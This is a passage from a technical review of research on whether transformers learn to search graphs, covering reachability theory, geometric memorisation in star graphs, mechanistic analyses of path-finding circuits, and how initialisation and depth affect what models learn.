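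∂loss/∂reach(j, k) = Σᵢ N(i, j) · p(k | i, j) − Σᵢ N(i, j, k)

The first sum is how often the model predicts that k comes next on the way to j, and the second is how often k actually comes next. If k never comes next on any training path to j, the second sum is zero, so gradient descent keeps lowering reach(j, k) even if the graph has a path from k to j. The edge table follows the same rule. The model therefore learns the edges that occur in the training paths, but it learns that k leads to j only if k appears after the start on some training path to j.

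For example, suppose the training paths are A → B, A → E → F and B → D → C. The graph has a path from A to C through B and D, but no training path joins the two parts. If the model has to go from A to C, it has these candidates for the first step:

| Next node | Edge from A | Appears after the start on a training path to C | Correct first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | yes | no | yes |
| E | yes | no | no |
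| D | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | no |

B is the start of the only training path to C, so the reach table doesn't record that B leads to C. Nothing the model has learned favors B over the dead end E, and the model might even go straight to D or C, although A has no edge to either.

The usual loss does not rule out learning such pairs, although the gradient does not lead the simplified model to the right entry. Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that the loss does prevent it, because learning these pairs would raise the training loss. But the training data contain no example with A as the current node and C as the target, so a model could answer this question correctly without changing any of its predictions on the training data. In the simplified model, raising reach(C, B) does affect other predictions, because the same entry applies at every current node, but the loss barely rises if the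 edge table already rules out moving to B from those nodes.

### What trained models store

The same group also trained full transformers, including their embeddings and attention, on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. With 100 or 200 nodes, the one-layer models attended almost entirely to the target when choosing the next node, as in the construction. The weights corresponding to the edge table closely matched the real edges. The reach weights were high for pairs of nodes that the training paths covered. For pairs that could be inferred only by joining paths, the weights were almost the same as for pairs with no path. Increasing the layers and heads from one each to six each made little difference to accuracy.

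They sort the test questions by degree, which is roughly the number of steps the model must take without help from the reach table. A question has degree 0 if the start appears anywhere after the first node on some training path to the target. It has degree 1 if this is true of one of the start's neighbours but not of the start itself, and degree 2 if the model has to go one edge further. In the example, going from A to C has degree 2. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on random graphs of 100 nodes. Models trained on next-token prediction were about 93% accurate at degree 0 but only 64% accurate at degree 2.

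The model could reach 64% accuracy without inferring most of the missing pairs. Several neighbours of the start may lead to the target in these graphs, so a guess among the start's neighbours is often right. The stored weights are better evidence that the model lacks information about these pairs.

The ALPINE models also did almost perfectly on Blocksworld, a block-stacking planning puzzle that has 73 possible states with four blocks. But this test included no questions of degree 2 or more, so it gives no evidence about whether models can join separate paths.

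### Predicting two nodes ahead

Zhong and colleagues tested whether multi-token prediction recovers the missing pairs. In their simplified model, a transfer matrix T turns the scores for the next node into scores for the node after it. They prove that the loss on this later node pushes T towards the graph's edges if the model already predicts the next node well. T can then help correct the reach table.

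Suppose the training data in the example also contain the path G → H → D → C. At G, the model has to predict D two steps ahead. Because the graph has an edge from B to D, raising the score for B as the next node also raises the score for D. Minimizing the loss therefore increases the missing entry, reach(C, B), although B is not on this path. It also increases edge(G, B), even though the graph has no such edge.

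To measure both effects, they set T to the true edges and trained the rest of the simplified model. In the reach table, pairs that the training paths covered had an average weight of 0.63, pairs that the second loss should add had 0.34, and all others had −0.01. The model thus gained much of the missing information, while the false edges it learned had an average weight of only 0.16, compared with 1.90 for real ones.

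Accuracy gains were smaller. The enhanced versions in the table replace T with a six-layer transformer and also give it the correct next node during training. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two tokens, separate heads | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Two tokens, enhanced | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |
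| Three tokens, separate heads | 90.8 | 83.4 | 62.2 | 34.6 |
| Three tokens, enhanced | 93.6 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 45.2 |

Even the best version failed on more than half of the hardest questions. This may be because, according to the theory, predicting two nodes ahead extends what the model has observed by only one edge, which does not let it join paths of arbitrary length.

The method also helps only when the vectors are long enough. On graphs of 300 nodes with vectors of length 120, predicting two tokens lowered accuracy at degree 2 from 56% to 50%. With vectors of length 320, it did slightly better than next-token training.

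### Star graphs with 10,000 arms

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues report much better results in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained 12-layer transformers on a single large star graph. The training data included every edge in both directions and complete paths to 75% of the arm ends. In the test, the model received the end of one of the other arms and had to write the path to it from the start node. The test arms shared only the start node with the training paths.

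One graph had 5,000 arms of length 4, another had 10,000 arms of length 5, and the third had 10,000 arms of length 9. The paper lists these lengths as 5, 6 and 10 because it counts the start node. Accuracy on the unseen arms was as high as 100% and in every case far above chance (at most one in 5,000). When the graph was in the prompt instead, the same kind of transformer stayed at chance even on a graph with only two arms of length 4.

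Next, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the model only on single edges and the first node of each training path. It still predicted the first node on unseen arms with up to 100% accuracy. The model had no supervision on the intermediate steps and no shorter arms to train on. Models given the graph in the prompt had failed under the same conditions.

The models that memorised the graph learned the nodes of a path in no particular order, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless models learned the nodes nearest the target first. This suggests that the models that memorised the graph did not learn to follow the path backwards one edge at a time.

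### A map instead of a lookup table

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by how the model stores the graph. They compare two ways of scoring whether node v is next to node u, where φ(u) is the vector for u:

lookup: score(u, v) = φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v)

geometric: score(u, v) = φ(u) · φ(v)

With lookup storage, also called associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular, and the matrix W contains the edges. To get from 22 to 40, the model has to look up one edge after another. With geometric storage, the positions of the vectors reflect the shape of the graph. The plain-language summary of *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* compares lookup storage to a table of neighbouring countries and geometric storage to an atlas.

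This makes the first node of a star graph easy to find. If the vectors for 40, 17 and 22 point in roughly the same direction, the model only has to check which neighbour of the start node has a vector close to that of 22. This takes one comparison, however long the arm is.

The trained embeddings fit this description. The vector for the last node on an arm was closer to the vector for the first node on that arm than to the vectors for first nodes on other arms, even when the arm's complete path was not in the training data. With the embeddings frozen at their random initial values, the model failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data.

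It may seem odd that training on single edges can place distant nodes close together. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take two separate chains, a – b – c and d – e – f, and write down the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal. The entry for a and c is 0, since no edge joins them. Like any symmetric matrix, this one is a sum of terms of the form λvvᵀ, where v is an eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue. For the first chain, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and its eigenvector gives a, b and c the values 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5. If a model keeps only the largest term for each chain, the entries become

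- a and b: 2.41 · 0.5 · 0.71 ≈ 0.85
- a and c: 2.41 · 0.5 · 0.5 ≈ 0.60
- a and d: 0

Dropping the smaller terms connects a with c, but not with the other chain. The large terms also dominate the higher powers of the adjacency matrix, which count longer walks.

Networks with only an embedding layer tend to do something similar. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained such networks on edges, the embedding vectors came to use only a few of the leading eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a closely related matrix, although they had enough dimensions to represent all of them. The transformers' embeddings had a similar but less regular structure. The group conjectures that transformers mix geometric storage with some lookup storage.

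### Why training produces a map

As the title of the paper admits, it is unclear why training arrives at geometric storage when a lookup table would fit the edges equally well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reject four simple explanations:

- Practice at finding paths is not necessary, because models trained only on edges also developed the geometry. When the group then trained these models to find paths, they reached high accuracy on unseen arms, though only briefly before it collapsed.
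- The models have enough room for a lookup table. According to an earlier theoretical result, a layer with vectors of length 384 can store roughly 384², or 147,000, associations. The graph with 10,000 arms of length 5 has 50,000 edges, or 100,000 counting both directions.
- A lookup table is not harder to find. On small graphs, a wide network with frozen embeddings learned one in two training steps, while the geometry took a hundred or more.
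- The geometry is not much more compact. A lookup table grows with the number of edges and a geometry with the number of nodes, but a star graph has almost as many edges as nodes.

The experiments on ease of learning used graphs of about 16 nodes, so their results may not apply to a graph of 50,000. A small network ended up with pure lookup storage instead of the geometry when its embeddings started with much larger random values and the learning rate was low. The group acknowledges that a subtler measure of complexity might explain why training usually favours the geometry.

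*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) presents independent evidence that embeddings can store facts in this way. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to memorise random pairings of subjects with attributes. They proved that vectors of only logarithmic length are enough if each subject's vector is a sum of its attributes' vectors and a small MLP picks out the requested one. Gradient descent found solutions of this kind. When they gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the same MLP worked for entirely new pairings without further training, so it had not stored the facts itself. But random pairings contain no long paths, so this result does not explain how embeddings come to reflect distances in a graph.

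### Search or stored structure

The model that memorises a star graph probably does little searching when it answers. Training has already placed nodes on the same arm close together, much as the reach table in ALPINE contains its answers in advance. The evidence is not conclusive, because Noroozizadeh and colleagues did not move individual vectors in a trained model to see whether its answers changed. The models also had 12 layers and extra blank tokens, which sped up learning, so they may have done some further computation. But success on this task is no reason to expect a model could search a graph it has not memorised.

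Closeness is also a poor guide on many other graphs. In one variant, every node beyond the start had two children, so the model had to choose a branch at each step. Accuracy was still above chance, but the task was much harder when the test branches did not overlap with the training paths. Closeness also doesn't capture the direction of an edge, because φ(u) · φ(v) equals φ(v) · φ(u). In the example about Alice, "mammal" and "bird" both lead to "warm-blooded" and would be close together on a map, but no directed path joins them.

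The results contradict ALPINE's broader claim that transformers cannot learn unobserved reachability with the current loss. Under ALPINE's definition, finding the path from 12 to 22 using only its edges would be a question of degree 3. The gradient theorem still holds because it assumes that the nodes' vectors are fixed in advance, which rules out geometric storage.

The full transformers in ALPINE did learn their embeddings, so their failure to join paths is harder to explain. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that those models needed training on individual edges as well as on paths. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Zhong and colleagues included every edge in their training data as a path of its own and still found a sharp drop in accuracy at degree 2. However, they gave each edge in only one direction, and transformers trained only on forward edges also failed on the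 large star graphs. ALPINE's graphs also differ from the star graphs in being directed networks with many alternative routes, where nearby nodes often have no path between them. Training on the same star graph in both formats, with and without reversed edges, would separate these explanations.

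## Identifying the algorithm a trained model runs

A model that answers correctly on new graphs has not memorised the answers, but it may still rely on a shortcut such as counting edges. Even if it does search, it could follow edges back from the target, merge sets of reachable nodes or compare distances, and each method would give the same answers. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell these methods apart.

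### Three kinds of evidence

Interventions change something inside the network while it runs. For example, a researcher can block an attention connection or replace the vector at one position with the vector from a different prompt (activation patching). If the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts, the altered part helps produce the answer. This is causal evidence, but only for the parts and prompts tested, and blocking a connection can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

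Researchers can also look for structure in the weights or activations. Weights show what a component can do. For example, Ye and colleagues measured how much of a model's weights was used to find paths and how much to count edges. To see what information is present in the activations, researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict, for example, a node's parent from the network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it.

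Researchers can track when a pattern or ability appears during training. If a model becomes accurate before a pattern forms, the pattern cannot explain the accuracy. If both appear together, one may cause the other, or both may result from a third change.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show that probes can be misleading. They trained ten-layer transformers to find the digit at position D when a number N is written in base B. The quotient N / B^D is a natural intermediate step towards the answer, ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B, and a probe could read it almost perfectly from the position that holds D. To test whether the network used the quotient from there, they replaced what the answer positions read from that position with values from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different N or B, no answer changed. When it had a different D, 99.8% of the answers switched to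 the correct ones for that prompt. The answer positions were therefore reading only D, although the quotient was also available. Probes also did fairly well on untrained networks, so their success is not clear evidence of what training produced.

### A backward chain in a binary tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, combined probes with interventions. They trained a causally masked transformer, with six layers and one attention head per layer, on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes each. The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the target (always a leaf) and the root. The model outputs the path from the root to the target, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of new trees.

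The model succeeded even though it learned by ordinary next-token prediction and wrote the path forwards, as in the star-graph experiments that failed. The trees probably helped it learn because, like the ones Huang and colleagues used, they contain easier versions of the same decision.

Suppose the path is 12 → 40 → 17 → 33, and the model is at 12 and has to predict 40. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, it does this in three layers:

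1. For each edge, the first layer copies the start node to the position of the end node, so the position for 33 now also holds 17. The final position, where the model makes its prediction, copies the target, 33.
2. In the second layer, the final position finds the edge that ends at 33 and copies 17.
3. In the third layer, it finds the edge that ends at 17 and copies 40.

They call the heads in the second and later layers deduction heads. The first two layers work much like the two-layer circuit that Huang and colleagues derived for the smallest star graph. Six layers are enough to climb five edges from the target. The chain of deduction heads must also stop in time. When the root is only four edges from the target, the sixth-layer head no longer acts as a deduction head.

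### Testing the chain

Probes support the first step. Before the first layer, a probe can hardly recover an edge from the position of its end node (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). After the first layer, the score is 1.00. At the position of the start node, it is only 0.19, as expected with a causal mask. The weights also support this step, since the first head's matching scores are highest between an end node's position and the one just before it.

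The main intervention is called causal scrubbing. If the head in layer ℓ only writes the node that lies ℓ − 1 edges above the target, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. For example, if 40 lies two edges above the target in both trees, one can swap the outputs of the third layer without harm. The score is

recovered performance = (L_swapped − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

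where L_swapped is the loss after the swap, L_model is the normal loss and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The score is 1 if the swap does no harm.

Brinkmann and colleagues recovered close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but swapping the outputs of the last two layers made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

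This test is stricter than blocking a head because it checks what the head's output contains. But the score would also be close to 1 if the network ignored the head, so the result shows only that the output contains nothing else important. Evidence that the network uses the node has to come from the probes and weights.

### Spare tokens and a fallback rule

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at positions it no longer uses for anything else, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If the final position has climbed from 22 through 33 to 17, and a register token has climbed from 17 through 40 to 12, the last layers can join the two pieces at 17.

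The register tokens come before the target in the prompt, so their starting nodes can't depend on it. Most have a default starting node. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or has not yet appeared. These defaults are partly visible in the first layer's weights.

To test whether register tokens matter, the group replaced their contents after the fourth layer with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little on paths of five, but a large effect on longer ones. The positions therefore matter for long paths, but because the intervention replaced everything stored there, it does not show that the stored pieces of path are the reason. The evidence for that comes from a probe, which recovered the expected pieces with an F1 score of 0.93.

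The last two layers also apply a simple rule: each edge lowers the score of the node where it ends and raises the score of the node where it starts, except that edges leaving the current node do not count. For most nodes inside the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. Leaves lose points, while children of the current node that have children of their own gain points. The rule therefore steers the model away from dead ends without locating the target. Causal scrubbing recovered most of the performance at every path length when the group left the contributions of the register tokens and this rule untouched.

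So even this small model combines a search with a heuristic. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model was trained on edges in random order. The order matters because of the causal mask, as in Frydenlund's experiments. Brinkmann and colleagues report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with different register tokens, but they did not study this in detail.

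### Rebuilding a computation from its parts

Saparov and colleagues developed a method that does not require a guess about the algorithm at the outset. For a given prompt, it works as follows:

1. Set each attention weight at the final position in the last layer to zero, then to a large value. Keep those where either change clearly lowers the score of the model's answer.
2. Do the same in the earlier layers, and keep the weights that affect either the answer or the operations found in the first step.
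3. Find out what each of these operations depends on. To do this, replace a node number with one that is not in the graph, or blank out a position, and check whether the query still matches the key.
4. Starting from the first layer, keep only operations whose necessary information has already arrived, and only if they lead to the answer.

The result is a diagram of how information reached the answer for that one prompt. Saparov and colleagues then checked whether the diagram matched path merging. Take the path 12 → 40 → 17 → 33 → 22. Once the network has read the edges, the position for 12 holds the set {12, 40}, the position for 40 holds {40, 17}, and so on. Path merging can then connect 12 to 22 in two layers:

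| Layer | Set at 12 before | Set it copies | Set at 12 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {12, 40} | {40, 17}, from the position for 40 | {12, 40, 17} |
| 2 | {12, 40, 17} | {17, 33, 22}, from the position for 17 | {12, 40, 17, 33, 22} |

The position for 17 also merged two sets in the first layer, so it can supply 22 in the second. Each merge here is maximal, meaning that it uses the largest sets available. But a node appears in the prompt once for every edge it belongs to, and its positions may hold different sets. If 12 copied from a position for 17 that still held only {17, 33}, it would need a third layer to reach 22.

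The group tested 2,000 prompts, 100 for each lookahead, from the naive and balanced distributions. A prompt counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried all of the path's nodes to the final position. Path merging explained almost all the prompts for the trained models, but the method did not find path merging in an untrained network. This control matters because a search through thousands of small operations might find merges in any network.

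Many of the merges were not maximal, because the models had more layers than the training graphs required. This fits the earlier finding that a model trained on shorter lookaheads could extend its search only slightly.

These results are good evidence that the models merge paths, but they don't rule out other methods. The final check discards any operation that doesn't fit path merging. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use other algorithms or heuristics on some prompts. A further test would be to run the network with only the merges left in place and see whether it still gives the same answers.

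### Shortest paths from distances between edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) describe a method for finding paths without following edges in sequence. They trained transformers with a causal mask to write the shortest path between two nodes in undirected graphs of three to ten nodes. One layer was not enough, but two-layer models reached 99.4% accuracy on new graphs.

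In these prompts, a marker token follows each edge. After the first layer, the vectors at these markers tend to be close together when their edges are close in the graph. Cohen and colleagues compared this arrangement with one based on the line graph, which has a node for each edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The coordinates in the line-graph arrangement come from eigenvectors of the line graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections.

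A small graph shows how such a map can guide a search. Take the chain 31 – 5 – 12 – 40 – 17. Its line graph is a chain of four nodes, and the eigenvector with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue gives each edge one coordinate:

| Edge | Coordinate |
|---|---|
| 31 – 5 | 0.58 |
| 5 – 12 | 0.41 |
| 12 – 40 | −0.41 |
| 40 – 17 | −0.58 |

To get from node 12 to node 17, the algorithm compares the edges at 12 with the edge at 17, which has the coordinate −0.58. The edge from 12 to 5 is 0.99 away from that coordinate and the edge from 12 to 40 is 0.17 away, so the next node is 40. The algorithm repeats this comparison at every node until it reaches the target. Cohen and colleagues call this procedure Spectral Line Navigation.

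They inferred the procedure from two observations. Distances between the model's edge vectors correlated at 0.92 with distances on the spectral map, using four coordinates for each. In the second layer, one head attended mainly to edges at the current node and another to edges at the target. The procedure was right 99.3% of the time when they ran it without the neural network.

The close match in accuracy is weak evidence that the model runs this procedure, because any good shortest-path method would score about the same. It would be stronger evidence if the two made the same mistakes. The 99.3% also appears to depend on choosing whichever number of eigenvectors works for each graph. One was enough for about 80% of graphs, but the others needed more, and a model would have to choose the number without knowing the answer.

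A model that stored ordinary distances might show a similar correlation, because edges that are close on the spectral map are usually also few steps apart. The group also averaged the model's distances over 100 versions of each graph with renumbered nodes and reordered edges, whereas the model has to solve each prompt in one pass.

Cohen and colleagues tested one prediction, that the vectors must be longer than the largest possible number of edges, which is 45 for ten nodes. Models with vectors of length 64 learned the task, while a model with vectors of length 32 failed unless the graphs had fewer edges. But the same result would be expected from any method that needs space for every edge, and it is hard to see why a map with only a few coordinates would need such long vectors. The paper reports no interventions on the model's activations, so Spectral Line Navigation remains a plausible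 hypothesis about what the model does.

### Why the algorithms may differ

| | Brinkmann and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | binary trees, 16 nodes | directed without cycles, up to 41 nodes | undirected, 3 to 10 nodes |
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Causal mask | yes | no | yes |
| Output | whole path | next node | whole shortest path |
| Proposed algorithm | climb from the target, join pieces | merge sets of reachable nodes | compare distances between edges |
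| Interventions | swaps of head outputs and register contents | changes to attention weights and inputs | none reported |

Some of the differences make sense given the types of graph. Climbing from the target involves no choices in a tree, but a node in a general directed graph may have several parents, and a set can hold them all. An undirected graph has no fixed backward direction, and finding the shortest path requires some information about distance.

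Depth probably matters too. Two layers are too few to climb nine edges one at a time, so Cohen and colleagues' models needed another method. Six layers are enough to climb many paths in a small tree at one edge per layer. For the longest paths, the tree model also joins pieces, so its method is fairly similar to path merging. Ma and Sojoudi's deeper networks also roughly double their lookahead with each added layer, but the group built them by hand.

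The output format can remove the need for multiple layers. Yang and colleagues based their tree task on the one Brinkmann and colleagues studied, and found that one layer was enough when the model could first write out the path from the goal up to the root.

These explanations are still guesses, because the three studies differ in too many ways at once. To check them, one would have to change the graphs, the depth and the output format separately and apply the same tests to each model.

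### Similar accuracy, different mechanisms

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison of five versions of a four-layer transformer, all trained on the same 400,000 directed graphs. Each model must decide which of two candidate nodes is reachable from a start node, and the correct one is three to six edges away. One version answers directly, one first writes out the shortest path, and one gets six blank pause tokens. The other two are latent models, which feed an internal vector back in as input over six steps before answering.

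All versions except the direct one did well on new problems of the same depth. On problems with 7 to 12 edges, the latent models did best and the version that wrote out the path did worst.

To find out why, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs with the same correct answer but different numbers of edges at certain nodes. In the training data, correct candidates tended to have fewer incoming edges. The direct and pause-token versions relied heavily on this clue. The version that wrote out the path hardly used it, but tended to choose its first step by counting the edges at the start node's neighbours. The latent models depended much less on either clue.

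Training on written steps therefore does not guarantee that a model learns to search. This is probably because the written path, unlike a depth-first trace, contained no search, so the model still had to choose the correct first step in advance.

Cheng and Zhang then studied the latent model whose answer can depend only on its internal vectors, not directly on the prompt. They used pairs of prompts that differed in two edges at a certain distance from the start and had different correct answers. Replacing an internal vector with the one from the other prompt could switch the answer. This worked from the early steps on when the differing edges were close to the start, but only at later steps when they were farther away, as one would expect if the model extends a set of reachable nodes outwards.

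They also reduced the 20 components that update the internal vector (16 attention heads and four MLPs) to eight by replacing the other 12 with their average outputs. On new problems with 7 to 12 edges, the reduced network's output matched the full network's 90.9% of the time. When they kept eight randomly chosen components instead, the match rate was 55.8%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This control is stricter than a comparison with an untrained network because the random components come from the same trained model. However, this network reuses its layers at each step, and an ordinary transformer may not learn the same circuit in a single pass.

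### From attention maps to mechanisms

Attention maps show where a position gets its information, but not what information it gets or whether the answer depends on it. In Darade and Thorat's model, the answer positions attended to a position that contained the quotient but took only the digit position from it. The attention map would look the same if they had taken the quotient.

Low attention weights can also matter. Saparov and colleagues found layers in which a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the low weight on that token conveyed the information, so their method tests the effect of raising each attention weight as well as removing it. A map that highlights only the largest weights would not show this signal.

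These problems affect the evidence from Xu and colleagues, who measured how much attention fell on the correct arm of a star graph, and from Cohen and colleagues, who identified two heads by inspection. In both cases, the pattern fits the proposed mechanism, but neither group changed the attention to see whether the answers changed. Brinkmann and colleagues also used attention maps to find their register tokens, but then tested these positions by intervening on them.

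### From a drop in the loss to a circuit

In star graphs, the first sudden drop in the loss usually occurs when the model learns to name any neighbour of the start node. This requires no search, so a sudden drop is not enough evidence that a search circuit has formed.

A drop can also result from memorising a graph. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, trained models to find paths in parts of one fixed graph. Each prompt listed the edges of one part. When the full graph had ten nodes and the prompts left out 40% or 60% of its edges, the models first learned to find paths in the full graph without seeing any edges. They took longer to learn to use only the edges in the prompt. With 50 nodes, the models took longer to memorise the full graph and learned to use the prompt sooner. Even then, their paths often included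 edges from the full graph that were not in the prompt.

Dai and colleagues traced how the trained models combined information from separate edges. To predict 5 in the path 4 → 5 → 7, for example, one model combined the edges 4 – 5 and 5 – 7. This resembles path merging on a very small scale. But during training they tracked only accuracy, so their results do not show when the models began combining edges this way.

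A circuit may also form gradually but improve the model's accuracy sharply only near the end. Suppose an answer requires five correct lookups in a row. If each lookup is right 50% of the time, the model answers correctly 3% of the time. With 80% accuracy per lookup, it answers correctly 33% of the time, and with 95%, 77% of the time.

The order in which abilities appear during training can help identify the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues' models first learned paths with a single edge, then improved on all longer paths at the same time. This is more consistent with a method that compares distances than with one that extends its reach one step at a time. But a chain of lookups could produce the same pattern if its layers shared a part that was learned last.

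Two models can finish training with the same loss function and accuracy but different mechanisms. A forum post, *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer* (2026), describes two eight-layer transformers that combine six symmetries of a triangle in order. The first trained initially on only the final answer and then on every token, while the second trained on every token from the start. Both were almost perfectly accurate. In the first, most of the intermediate results appeared one after another in successive layers, and erasing them at the layer where the model needed them ruined its accuracy. In the second, the intermediate results never appeared, and the answer began to emerge by the third layer, too early for the model to have taken six steps in sequence.

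The tests rule out the step-by-step method but don't identify the method the second model used. The author concludes that it had memorised a table of 46,656 combinations, but it might instead have combined the symmetries in pairs, which takes only about three rounds. Results also varied with the random seed.

Linking a drop in the loss to a circuit would require repeating the causal tests at many points during training. Brinkmann et al. and Saparov et al. report such tests only for fully trained models, apart from the untrained control. Ye et al. came closer by tracking the weights for path-finding and edge-counting throughout training, but only in a one-layer model on eight-node graphs. A stronger test would be to prevent one head from learning and see whether the drop still occurs.

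## Initialisation, depth and model size

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different mechanisms, and one may succeed while the other fails. The seed sets the initial weights, so some failures to learn search may come from unfavourable initial weights. Others may come from having too few layers or too small a network.

### Fourteen runs for each graph size

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers with a hidden size of 16 on their balanced distribution and gradually increased the size of the graphs. For each maximum size they trained 14 models from different seeds, each on 236 million examples. They counted a run as converged if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. The share of runs that converged fell as the graphs grew, eventually to almost zero.

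Some seeds worked and others failed under the same conditions, so luck clearly plays a part. Retraining can make up for an unlucky seed only if each run has a reasonable chance of success. The chance that at least one of 14 runs succeeds is 77% if each run has a 10% chance, but 13% if each has a 1% chance. Restarting therefore becomes impractical on larger graphs. Some of the failed runs might also have converged with more examples, because the cut-off counts slow runs as failures.

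A shortage of layers is an unlikely explanation. If the reach doubles with each layer, eight layers cover 256 edges, far more than any path in the 41-node graphs of the main experiments. Xu and colleagues also found that adding layers did not help their small transformer search longer arms. In selection-inference, Saparov and colleagues found that the models picked visited nodes well but, in large graphs, did poorly at naming those nodes' unvisited children. Naming a child does not take a long chain of steps, so depth is unlikely to be the obstacle there either.

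### Wider networks

To test model size, the same group fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and trained networks of widely varying width, with four seeds for each size. The loss first fell to about 1 and stayed there for a while. Larger models reached this plateau after fewer examples, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get past it.

A loss of 1 means the model gives the correct node a probability of about 37%, roughly what it would get by guessing among two or three candidates. The plateau may therefore be the stage where the model has learned to name a neighbour of the start node, as in star graphs. If so, extra width speeds up learning this lookup but not learning to search. Models with a causal mask and a more modern positional encoding showed the same pattern, although this test used only two seeds per setting.

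These experiments don't show what much larger models would do. All the networks were small, and the comparison of model sizes used one graph size and varied only the width. Four seeds are also too few to detect a modest improvement, since four runs that each have a 10% chance of success will all fail 66% of the time. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that search might emerge at a much larger scale. The language models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned learned arms at most two edges longer than their small transformer did, but the training data also differed, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

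### How the starting weights can select a solution

Among successful runs, the random initialisation may influence which search the model learns. Saparov and colleagues examined two trained models on graphs with a lookahead of 9. In one, nodes on the path copied information from the node just before them in the first two layers, from two nodes back in the third, and from four nodes back in the fourth. Each node was collecting the nodes that lead to it, which amounts to a search backwards from the goal. The other model seemed to search backwards in some layers and forwards in others. The researchers suspect that the random seed caused the difference, but the two models had also trained on different ranges of lookahead.

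Some starting points also hinder learning in the proofs. When all weights start at zero, next-token training gives the first layer of Huang and colleagues' circuit almost no useful signal, and one constant starting point can leave Ma and Sojoudi's backtracking head permanently inactive. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which leaves the question of how large they should be.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, studied this with arithmetic. Each input contains a number x followed by two symbols, and each symbol stands for an operation:

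- symbol 1: add 5
- symbol 2: add 1
- symbol 3: subtract 2
- symbol 4: subtract 8

The model has to apply both operations. Of the 16 possible pairs of symbols, 14 had correct answers in training. For the pair 3 4, the training data gave a deliberately wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10. The pair 4 3 never appeared. A model that has learned the separate operations should answer x − 10 for 4 3, while a model that treats 4 3 as equivalent to 3 4 should answer x − 6.

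Models with small initial weights tended to answer x − 10, while those with larger weights tended to answer x − 6. With even larger weights, deep models did badly on their training pairs. The group drew each weight with a standard deviation of 1/dˢ, where d is the number of inputs to the layer and s is the setting they varied. For 256 inputs, s = 0.5 gives 1/16 and s = 0.75 gives 1/64. For each setting, they trained models with nine learning rates and reported the highest accuracy for each of the two answers. The results therefore show which solutions models can reach from a given starting scale more than how reliably they reach them.

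The two kinds of model also moved information differently. Models that answered x − 6 combined the two symbols in the first layer before bringing in the number, so they represented 3 4 and 4 3 almost identically. Models that answered x − 10 brought the number to each symbol separately in the first layer, then combined the results in the second.

### Why small weights favour shared rules

Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a network initialised with small weights has to build up its capacity during training, and so learns whichever solution fits the data using the least capacity. Learning four operations needs less capacity than learning ten rules for unordered pairs, which needs less than memorising every answer.

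A simplified calculation shows how a small start can produce this preference. Suppose the output depends on the product of two weights, u and v, and training pushes the product upwards with strength s. While the product is small,

du/dt = s · v and dv/dt = s · u

If u and v start out equal, both grow in proportion to e^(st). Suppose one such product has a strength of 2 and another has a strength of 1. If all the weights start at 0.1, those in the weaker product have reached 0.32 by the time those in the stronger one reach 1. If they start at 0.001, the weaker ones have reached only 0.03. A smaller start therefore gives the strongest signal more time to outgrow the weaker ones and fit the data before they have much effect.

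A rule for a single symbol helps with seven of the 16 pairs, while a rule for one unordered pair helps with at most two, so the shared rule plausibly gets the stronger signal. The models with small initial weights also showed condensation, meaning the weights of many neurons lined up in a few directions. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes a strong correlation between condensation and reasoning. This fits the explanation but does not show that condensation causes the better generalisation.

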